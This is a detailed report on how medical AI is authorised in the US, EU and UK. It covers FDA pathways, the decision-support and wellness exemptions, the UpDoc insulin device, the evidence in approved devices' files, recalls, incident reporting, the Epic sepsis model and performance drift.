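# Who Certifies That a Medical AI Is Ready: Regulators, Clinical Bodies and the Evidence They Would Need

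## Who can approve a medical AI today, and which products nobody reviews

Medical AI is software that uses information about a patient, or about medicine in general, to produce something a clinician or patient may act on. It may mark a suspicious spot on an X-ray, estimate someone's risk of a stroke, or answer a question in ordinary language. Hospitals have used X-ray software of this kind for years, but systems that hold a conversation are newer. Companies build them on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The better models now do very well on questions written for medical licensing exams.

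Suppose a company has such a model, which gets nine in ten exam questions right, and wants to put it in a phone app that advises people on their symptoms. A man of 58 tells the app he has had pressure in his chest for forty minutes. Someone should have decided beforehand whether the app may answer him, and the exam score is a poor basis for that decision. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and a list of answers that includes the right one. The man provides no such list, and he may not mention that his arm aches. He may also read a cautious answer as permission to go back to bed. A medical graduate with the same score would still need years of supervised work before being allowed to advise him alone.

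The app needs to be ready, meaning safe and useful enough for a stated use, by stated users, in a stated setting. A model alone cannot be ready in this sense, because the same model might be ready to remind a cardiologist of a guideline but not to talk to a frightened man at home.

Nobody issues a certificate specifically for a medical AI's readiness. Several older permissions cover machines, organisations and people, and public discussion of medical AI tends to treat them as the same thing.

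| Permission | Who grants it | What it covers | Who can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearance | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices | One product, for the use its maker states | The FDA |
| Certification | A body, usually private, that checks against a published standard | A product, and often the maker's quality system | The certifying body; for medical devices in Europe, national authorities can also stop sales |
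| Accreditation | An accreditor, usually private | An organisation, such as a hospital or a testing laboratory | The accreditor |
| Professional licence | A state medical board in the US, the General Medical Council in the UK | A person, to practise medicine | The same board or council |

An accredited hospital can still buy bad software, and a licence belongs to a person whom a board can question, discipline and strike off. So at present, the only permissions with legal force for a product come from device law, which applies only if the product is a device.

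### How software comes before the FDA

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if it is "intended for use" in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. US law has no separate category for medical AI, so whether the FDA can regulate a product depends largely on its intended use. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a guide from the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives the example of a tool that transcribes a doctor's notes, which would probably fall outside the FDA's remit. If the same tool began to suggest diagnoses, the FDA could regulate that function as a device.

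The FDA can look beyond a maker's description of its product when deciding the product's intended use. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written for the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health-law centre, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile say the agency may also consider the product's design, the circumstances in which the maker distributes it, and what the maker knows about how customers actually use it. One function with a medical purpose is enough to bring a product under the FDA's authority, whatever its other functions.

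If the software is a device, the FDA classifies it by risk. Class I covers simple devices such as tongue depressors, and most Class I devices can go on sale without an FDA review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including many that use AI. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause grave harm. The route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

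Most makers use the 510(k) pathway. The maker picks a device already on the US market, called the predicate, and argues that the new product is substantially equivalent to it. The new product must have the same intended use and either the same technology or differences that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product. This often takes no clinical trial, as Sandalow and colleagues note, because the FDA judges how similar the product is to the predicate, and a clearance provides no more information than that comparison does.

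A new kind of product has no predicate, so the law puts it in Class III by default. The De Novo route lets a product of low or moderate risk avoid that class. The FDA examines the product on its own evidence, creates a new device type for it, and writes special controls that every product of the type must meet. Later makers can then use it as their predicate. This could matter a great deal for conversational AI, because competitors' products would be compared with the first one to get through.

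Premarket approval is the route for Class III devices. The maker has to show directly, with substantial clinical evidence, that the device is safe and effective, and few AI products have gone this way. News reports often call the outcome of all three routes "FDA approval". Strictly, the FDA approves devices only through this route, and "authorisation" covers all three.

Whatever the route, the permission covers the product as the maker described it. The maker states an intended use and the indications for use, meaning the conditions, patients and settings the product is for. If the maker later wants to change the software, it may have to ask the FDA again. Since 2019, makers have been able to reduce these repeat requests with a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA approves it in advance. The changes must stay within the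 original intended use, so a plan could cover retraining a chest-pain tool on newer data, but not turning it into a tool for headaches.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component through these routes, according to a spokesperson for its parent department quoted by MedTech Dive. She wrote that none of them was a generative device, meaning one that depends on a model producing new text or images. The typical AI device is narrower, and in July 2025, 77% of those on the FDA's list were for radiology.

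In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, FDA staff explained why these devices are hard to classify. A generative system can accept almost any free text, cover many medical specialties, and give different outputs for the same input. That makes it hard to confirm the limits of its intended use, and without those limits the FDA cannot easily assign the product a risk class or decide which rules apply. A company seeking clearance for a product that gives advice on chest pain, for example, has to account for users who will also ask about insulin and a model that will answer them. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comment on how to assess such devices.

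The staff also addressed who would apply for clearance. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. Its developer does not generally intend it as a medical device, but the company that builds the chest-pain app on it may well be making one. Clearance would cover the app, but not the underlying model or another product that runs on it, even if that product gave the same reply word for word.

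### Decision support that the law leaves out

Congress narrowed the FDA's reach in 2016. In the 21st Century Cures Act it took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device, among them some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician choose a test, a diagnosis or a treatment. The agency's current reading of this exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. A software function escapes device law only if it meets all four of these conditions:

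1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a practice guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

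The distinction between a signal and information is subtle. A single blood glucose result in a patient's record is information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A clinician's report of an abnormal heart rhythm is also information, so software that reads it can be exempt if it meets the other conditions. Software that reads the electrical trace the clinician worked from is a device, because the trace is a pattern.

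The fourth condition is the hardest for language models to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, what data it used, and how well the software did in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to her own patients. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual inputs. But FDA staff observed in 2024 that generative models learn from datasets so large that their developers typically cannot know everything in them. A maker may take another approach, as long as the clinician can check the basis for the advice. The obvious one is to show the guideline passage beside the advice. This helps the doctor check the advice, but the passage is not necessarily what produced it.

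Software also fails the fourth condition if it supports a critical and urgent decision. The FDA assumes that a clinician making such a decision will not stop to examine the software's reasoning, so it counts the software as a device however well the software explains itself. The agency's concern is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, which grows when there is no time to think.

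The main change in January 2026 concerned software that gives a single recommendation. Until then, the FDA had read the third condition as requiring a list of options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to add artificial options to tools even where guidelines pointed to one best path. A tool that offers one specific output still fails the third condition, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion. This means it will regard the tool as a device but not enforce the device requirements. No reviewer looks at the product, so for patients the effect is the same as an exemption, but the maker has less security because the agency can change its policy without asking Congress.

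In the guidance's examples, this discretion covers software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it "would remain the focus of FDA's oversight". The discretion also covers a tool that directs people with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon, but not a tool for acute back pain after an injury. The guidance gives no general test for when only one option is clinically appropriate. The closest it comes is an example in which software may offer a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable", which someone has to judge for each kind of patient.

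The maker decides whether its product meets the four conditions for the exemption, and if it concludes that it does, it can start selling without filing anything. The guidance doesn't legally bind the FDA or anyone else, so a company and the agency can disagree for a long time without either finding out.

### Wellness products

The Cures Act also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease from the definition of a medical device. The National Law Review article *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) presents the January revisions of the wellness and decision-support policies as part of the administration's push for deregulation and for innovation in health technology, including generative AI.

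The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) describes two groups of acceptable claims. A product may promise help with general matters like sleep, stress or fitness. It may also link healthy habits to a chronic disease where the link is well accepted, for instance by saying that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. If the product is also low risk, FDA staff do not intend to examine whether it is a device. The agency adds that falling under this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

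The FDA screens for risk by asking whether a product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether it involves an intervention or technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could endanger people without specific controls. These questions suit products that can injure people physically. Bad advice harms people through what they do or fail to do after reading it, so for software most of the protection has to come from the limits on claims and functions.

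The FDA no longer classes a product as wellness if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases, prompt a specific clinical action, or offer treatment guidance. The product may tell a user that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. An app could tell our man that a check-up might be worthwhile, but it would leave the wellness category if it mentioned a heart attack.

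Many companies work close to the boundary of what the FDA regulates. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises such firms, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers have a commercial reason to avoid review, because it takes time and money and nobody knows yet what the FDA will demand of a generative product. Sandalow and colleagues point out that consumers may not understand that the FDA has never reviewed these tools.

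### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on its own product, but for nearly everything above the lowest risk class it first needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which audits the quality system, examines the technical file and the clinical evidence, and can later suspend or withdraw the certificate.

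Software has its own classification rule, Rule 11. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess software in all three classes. An app that tells people whether their chest pain calls for an ambulance would be hard to place below Class IIb.

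In Europe too, the maker's intended purpose decides whether a product is a medical device, but Europe defines that purpose more narrowly than the US does. The European definition refers to what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. It has no open-ended list of other evidence from which officials may infer a purpose, so a company that consistently disclaims medical use probably has a stronger position in Europe than in the US.

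The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems on top of the device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third party to assess that device. Most AI devices need assessment by a notified body, so most are automatically high-risk. Their makers will have to meet further requirements, including ones on data governance, human oversight, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. A device that its maker may certify alone can avoid both the notified body and the high-risk duties, so the first decision about its class is unusually important.

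These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for medical devices in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July and now in force, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation, including medical devices. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of stand-alone uses, which are mostly outside medicine but include the triage of emergency patients. A company that applies to a notified body at the end of 2026 therefore has to meet only the device rules.

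Besides a delay, device trade associations had wanted a single procedure under the device regulations. The European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where its requirements would not apply directly. The final deal of May 2026 left devices where they were, but according to Taylor Wessing it gave the European Commission power to limit requirements that duplicate device law. The question is still open because the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the device regulations in December 2025 that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Device law would then become the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the proposal aims to speed up access to safe and innovative devices and make the industry more competitive, while keeping patient safety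 the highest priority.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) registers devices, polices the market and designates the private approved bodies that, as in the EU, do most of the assessing before sale. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that carry over older European risk classes. Those classes date from a time when little medical software existed outside machines, and under them the makers of many symptom checkers could place their products in Class I and certify them without outside review. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. In Northern Ireland, the EU's device regulations apply under the Windsor Framework and the MHRA implements them, according to a UK government memorandum on the European Commission's proposal. The same symptom checker could therefore need a notified body's assessment in Northern Ireland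 but only its maker's own certification in Great Britain.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose members include clinicians, patient representatives and technology companies. The commission advises on new rules for medical AI but does not approve products.

### One answer about chest pain, from three sources

Suppose the right reply to the 58-year-old man described earlier is, "Pressure in the chest that lasts this long can be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." Three products could give exactly this reply.

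An FDA-authorised device for this purpose might be intended for adults who report chest pain. Its maker would have stated that use and submitted evidence on how often the device misses an emergency and how often it sends people to hospital unnecessarily, and FDA reviewers would have read that evidence. If the device later did harm, the maker would have to report it, and the agency could order a recall. In the EU, a notified body would have done the review. According to the US health department, no such device runs on a generative model, so for now it would have to use something more rigid, such as a questionnaire with a fixed set of replies.

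If a hospital decision-support tool shows the same sentence to the doctor on duty, the tool is still a device. The exemption is at least possible because the reader is a professional, and the vendor may have fed the tool only typed reports and single laboratory results, which count as medical information. But one of the FDA's examples of a device is nearly identical. It is software that uses findings from ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The FDA counts it as a device because the output is specific and the decision is urgent. The vendor should therefore have gone to the FDA before selling the tool.

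A modest change of wording and setting can take the tool out of FDA review. Suppose it serves a cardiology clinic and, for a patient with occasional chest discomfort, offers a prioritised list of tests with the guideline behind each. The doctor has time to check the list, so the tool can meet all four conditions, and the FDA does not review it. The vendor has judged its own product, and the only other check is whatever the hospital does before switching it on. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like her own scrutinise AI tools a good deal, and that it is unclear who must make sure a tool keeps working over time.

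Finally, the man might ask a general chatbot with a health feature, such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. It can draw on health records that users upload, and OpenAI says it helps them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore healthcare and wellness strategies. The company states on its website that the product supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

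Neither of the exemptions above fits the chatbot's answer well. The wellness policy doesn't cover naming a heart attack and telling the user to call an ambulance. The decision-support exemption is for software that serves professionals, and the man is a patient. The FDA holds that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Whether the chatbot is a device therefore depends on its intended use. If OpenAI's disclaimer determines that use, the chatbot is not a device and the FDA has nothing to review.

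Martin and Peile argue that it does not settle the matter. They write that people will predictably use the product to avoid the time and expense of a doctor's visit, and that the FDA may infer intent from a company's choice to build it without guardrails against such use. That inference seems too quick. A search engine has no such guardrails either, and its owner knows that people look up their symptoms, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes it a medical device. Other facts in the Petrie-Flom Center essay are more persuasive. OpenAI sells this feature under the name of health, invites people to upload their records, and fits the answers to those records. A search engine's results page does much less of that. On these facts the FDA could make a respectable case that the product is a device, but so could OpenAI that it is not, and no court has had to decide the question.

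The FDA has shown little interest in pursuing this. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time of the January guidance, said of tools that simply provide information "like ChatGPT or Google" that "we're not going to outrun that lion", MeriTalk reported. He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. This position makes practical sense, because the FDA cannot check every answer a chatbot might give, and its staff had shrunk by nearly 15% in the two years to September 2025. But a chatbot that reads a man's records and then comments on his chest pain does more than a reference page, and Makary's remark does not make clear which tools he would count as simply providing information. None of the 32 examples of device software in the decision-support guidance is a general conversational assistant.

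No other body reviews the chatbot. State boards license people, and accreditors inspect organisations. A hospital could vet a chatbot for its patients, but someone using one at home doesn't have that protection. States have passed more than 200 laws on AI, by a Petrie-Flom Center count, but so far these mostly cover transparency, consumer protection and children's safety. In the EU, the language model under the chatbot comes under the AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) puts it, but this does not involve examining what the chatbot tells people about chest pain.

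Congress wrote the decision-support exemption for software that reaches patients through a trained professional, so in principle the chatbot has the weakest claim to go without review. In practice, the company that shows the sentence to the patient has so far needed no one's permission, while the vendor that shows it to an emergency doctor needs the FDA's.

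## Regulatory records: what evidence approved devices had, and what happened after release

When the FDA authorises a device, it publishes the date of the decision, the regulatory route the maker took and usually a summary of the evidence. Other FDA databases list recalls and reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A company with a new medical AI can use these records to see what evidence the agency accepted from earlier applicants, and a hospital can learn something about how those products fared after release.

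The FDA also keeps a list of devices that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, copied it in October 2026 and counted 1,614 authorisations, the latest from June. A product appears again each time the FDA authorises a new version, so the entries cover about 1,195 separate devices. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Of the 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96.2%) went through the 510(k) route, which relies on a comparison with an earlier product, and the other 61 went through De Novo or premarket approval.

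### How many devices had a trial

Three research teams have reviewed the public files to count how many of these devices had clinical trials. They covered different periods and used different denominators, so their percentages are easy to misquote.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Six summaries, or 0.9%, reported a randomised trial. The abstract's figure of 1.6% is a share of the 368 devices whose summaries named a study design. Three summaries reported outcomes for patients, such as survival.

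With another year of devices included, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) counted 903 in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. They found a clinical performance study in the files of 505 devices, an explicit statement that no study had been done in the files of 218, and no clear answer for the other 180. Twelve of the studies were randomised, which is 2.4% of the 505 and 1.3% of the 903. When the summary gave a study's design, it was usually retrospective, meaning that the maker ran the software on data hospitals had already collected.

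In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness, as their main measure.

| Study | Devices, and cut-off date | Trials found | Devices with patient outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, July 2023 | 6 randomised (0.9%) | 3 (0.4%) |
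| Windecker and colleagues | 903, August 2024 | 12 randomised (1.3%) | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, December 2025 | 34 registered, of any design (2.5%) | 3 (0.2%) |

The last paper's search was too limited to support its title. The team found registered trials mainly by following links on the FDA's summary pages, so it would have missed any trial that the maker had not linked there. It traced peer-reviewed publications from those trials for only 12 devices. Lin and colleagues, who searched the literature by device and maker name, found related research for 272 of their 691 devices. Much of that research will have been about accuracy rather than patients' health, but the gap between 12 and 272 is large enough to suggest that more than three devices have outcome data. The two counts of three in the table don't confirm each other, because one team counted FDA summaries and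 the other counted registered trials.

Randomised trials are rare in these files by every count. How much this matters depends on the device. About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are scanners and other imaging systems with some AI, and it would be odd to require a survival trial for a feature that reduces noise in a CT image. Tests on old X-rays can also reveal a good deal about software that marks possible fractures, because the images would have been the same without the software. But what a patient with chest pain tells an app depends on what it has just asked, so no archive contains the conversation that the app would have had. The most common kind of evidence in the FDA's files is therefore of limited use for a product that talks to patients.

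### UpDoc, a cleared product that talks to patients

In June 2026 a Californian company, UpDoc (2026), announced that the FDA had cleared the first medical-device software to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA had already cleared UpDoc's product on 23 December 2025, under the number K253281. On the day of the announcement, the consultancy Innolitics thought in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that UpDoc might mean a newer clearance that was not yet public. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, links the announcement to the December clearance, which is the natural reading.

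UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. Many people who take insulin need their dose raised in small steps until their blood glucose is in range, and in ordinary care each step may wait for the next clinic visit. With UpDoc, a clinician uses a web portal to set the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, doses, meals and symptoms to a phone app by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app replies with the next instruction. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, another law firm's account, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm works out the dose.

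Suppose the plan starts a patient on 20 units a night, with a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL, and adds two units whenever her average morning reading is above that range. If her readings average 160, the app sets her dose at 22 units. The same readings under the same plan always give 22, however chatty or confused the conversation was. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, the software also limits any change to 20% of the dose, here four units. If she reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and directs her to seek medical attention.

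This design made the 510(k) route possible. UpDoc named the d-Nav System as its predicate, an older product that calculates insulin doses from readings that patients type in or send from a glucose meter. The FDA classes both as drug dose calculators, under a regulation originally meant for calculators of lung function. Both help adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a clinician's prescription, and both calculate the dose from set rules. UpDoc could therefore present its conversation as a new way to enter data into a familiar kind of calculator. Innolitics thinks this is probably why the FDA did not ask for a De Novo application. It would have been much harder to find a predicate for a product in which the model chose the dose.

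The public evidence is in two documents, the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), with the maker's summary attached, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The decision summary lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The maker wrote in its own summary, "No clinical testing was performed."

UpDoc did report software, cybersecurity and usability tests, though. FDA reviewers write that clinicians who manage diabetes and patients with varying experience of technology could carry out all the critical tasks without dangerous errors. Because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm, the company's software documentation had to meet the standard for software with that risk, and the reviewers accepted it. Neither document gives the number of people in the usability studies or the number of mistakes they made.

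Innolitics considers the main risk in a product of this kind to be that the conversation passes a wrong fact to the calculator, and that seems right. If a patient's reading is 115, she says "one-fifteen", and the system records 150, the algorithm calculates correctly from the wrong number and may raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The app may read numbers back for confirmation, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen good test results, but the public documents don't give the rate of such errors, which is what a reader would most want to know. They also never mention a language model or AI, and the public knows of the model only because the company has talked about it.

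That omission may explain why UpDoc's announcement seems to contradict the health department's statement that the FDA has authorised no generative device. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (The Medical Futurist, 2026) likewise reports that no authorised device was powered by a language model. Officials may not call a device generative if the model only handles the conversation, or they may have overlooked UpDoc. The FDA builds its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* largely by searching public summaries for AI terms, which UpDoc's summary lacks, and it warns that the list is incomplete. Nobody outside the agency can count the devices that contain foundation models until it tags them, which it has said it will explore ways to do.

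### What UpDoc may change without asking

Along with the product, the FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan. The decision summary announces six categories of change and then lists five, and the maker's summary also has five:

- default settings and definitions, including the default glucose target, the maximum dose a clinician can configure, and which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar
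- newly approved insulins and updated dose ranges
- further dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates at meals
- the look of the app and the languages it supports
- new ways to bring in data, for example from another glucose sensor.

Every change must pass all of the company's automated tests. The dosing logic must continue to give the same dose for the same inputs, and data from a new source must match manual entries exactly.

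These conditions are strict for the calculator, but the plan gives less detail about the conversation. No category covers replacing the language model, which a company may want to do fairly often as better models come out and suppliers retire old ones. UpDoc would have to decide for itself whether such a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, get a new clearance. The plan also treats added languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as interface improvements. That is reasonable for printed instructions, but if it also applies to the spoken conversation, a new language could introduce new ways of mishearing a number, and the automated tests would have to be good enough to find them.

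UpDoc's clearance is for managing insulin, but the company's announcement describes a platform that also helps with laboratory orders and coordinates care teams. In September 2026 UpDoc (2026) said that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead the development of an "autonomous clinical AI system". Steptoe expects later applicants to give the model a little more of the decision with each product. If they do, the argument UpDoc used will get weaker each time, because it depends on the model deciding nothing about the dose.

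### The Stanford trial

UpDoc says its platform "follows" a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford. The trial, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), had good results. It studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. Clinicians adjusted insulin in the usual way for half of them. The other half checked in each day with a smart speaker, which asked for their readings and told them what dose to take under a plan their clinician had approved.

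Patients using the speaker took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. In the usual-care group, fewer than half had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 13 of the 16 people with the speaker had their glucose under control, compared with four of the 16 without it. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. The main reason for the difference seems to be that the speaker adjusted doses about seven times per patient, compared with fewer than two times in usual care.

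But the speaker ran on Amazon's Alexa with software that Nayak and colleagues describe as rules-based and deterministic, so the trial did not measure how often a large language model misunderstands patients. The trial supports the idea that frequent adjustments under a clinician's rules help people reach the right dose sooner, and it suggests that patients will talk to a machine every day for two months. It was small, all the participants spoke English, and patients reported most of the data themselves.

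Neither FDA document cites the trial, and the 510(k) argument didn't depend on it. The predicate, d-Nav, had also been tested in a randomised trial. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published that trial of 181 people in 2019, and blood glucose control improved more with the device than without it. Reasonable evidence therefore supports UpDoc's dosing function, though most of it comes from other products. For the conversational function, the public has to rely on the FDA's statement that the usability studies were adequate.

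Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), a trade press article, describes what the FDA cleared and then immediately presents the Stanford results as findings about "the technology". A hospital manager who read it could easily believe that the product on offer had been through a randomised trial.

### Recalls and incident reports

If the evidence before release is thin, problems may still show up afterwards, most visibly as recalls. In device law, a recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, or a removal from the market.

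*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

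More testing before release would probably have prevented some of these recalls, but a later study makes the link between testing and recalls look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of that gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology system with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

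Hardware mattered more, with makers recalling 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so their result may partly reflect scanners that had no clinical study and also had more parts that could fail. Lin and colleagues list recalls for short battery life and for a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. Other recalls on their list are closer to the concerns of this report, such as those for a device whose low sensitivity delayed diagnoses and one that logged the same blood glucose reading twice.

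Incident reports are harder still to interpret. The FDA collects them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, and clinicians may choose to. Lin and colleagues found 489 MAUDE reports concerning 36 of their 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Alshahrani cites Babic and colleagues, who analysed 943 reports and found that many of the events reflected user error and that the reports often lacked basic context, such as where the event had happened. With so little detail, it is difficult to say whether the AI contributed to an event.

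A lack of reports doesn't show that a device is safe either. Ren and colleagues searched both MAUDE and the safety notices that regulators publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search may have missed some reports because product names didn't match, but someone watching these sources could have had no warning about roughly half of the devices before their makers recalled them.

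Somebody has to notice that a device did something wrong before they can report it, and wrong advice is hard to notice. If an infusion pump stops, the nurse sees it. If software overlooks a small tumour, the radiologist may overlook it too, and when another doctor finds it two years later, nobody may remember that software was involved. A patient whose insulin app recorded a wrong reading will have high or low blood sugar, which people with diabetes have anyway. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so ten reports could come from a dangerous product or a very popular one. Companies that say their chatbots are not medical devices won't file device reports about them.

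### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a failure that incident reports would not have caught involves a model that had not gone through FDA review. Epic Systems, which sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use, included a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff could treat them early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, though Epic had published little about how well it worked.

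Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, in a study published in 2021. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. Wong's team found that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest much less well than Epic had reported.

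None of those misses would have looked like a malfunction on its own. A patient developed sepsis, the doctors recognised it somewhat late or in good time, and the software gave no alert. Researchers found the failure only by comparing every patient's scores with what had happened, whether or not there had been an alert. The model was an older statistical type and Epic has since overhauled it, so the figures don't show how it performs now. This kind of comparison is still the right way to find out whether a product works in a given hospital, but few hospitals have the staff to do it.

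### Performance drift

Even a good result of this kind goes out of date. Performance drift is a change in how well a system performs after release, and it can happen even if no one changes the software. Windecker and colleagues mention that it can happen when the patients change or when the hospital replaces the equipment that produces the data.

The first effect can be large. Suppose a tool correctly flags 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 of them and also 90 healthy people, so half its alerts are right. In a clinic where only 20 of every 1,000 have the disease, it flags 18 sick people and 98 healthy ones, so fewer than one alert in six is right. The accuracy rates its maker reported to the FDA haven't changed, but doctors in the second clinic will soon learn to ignore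 the tool.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic model because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the episode in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Staff noticed the problem because there were suddenly too many alerts. A drift towards too few would have been much easier to miss.

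Products built on language models can also drift because the supplier may update the model, after which the same sentence from a patient can get a different reply. A fixed calculator behind the conversation, as in UpDoc, limits the harm this can cause, but its inputs still come from the conversation.

The FDA does not have a settled way to measure any of this. In September 2025, when it had already authorised well over a thousand AI devices, it asked the public for practical ways to evaluate such devices in real use. It asked which measures of safety and effectiveness hospitals and companies rely on, where the data come from, and how they detect changes in a system's inputs and outputs. It also asked what should trigger a closer look, who responds, and how users' behaviour affects performance. The request proposed no new requirements.

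### The file as a precedent

Past clearances still matter because later makers build on them. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a blocked artery in the brain. Alshahrani counts 85 further clearances since then under the same product code. The special controls from that first grant shape the evidence expected for all of them.

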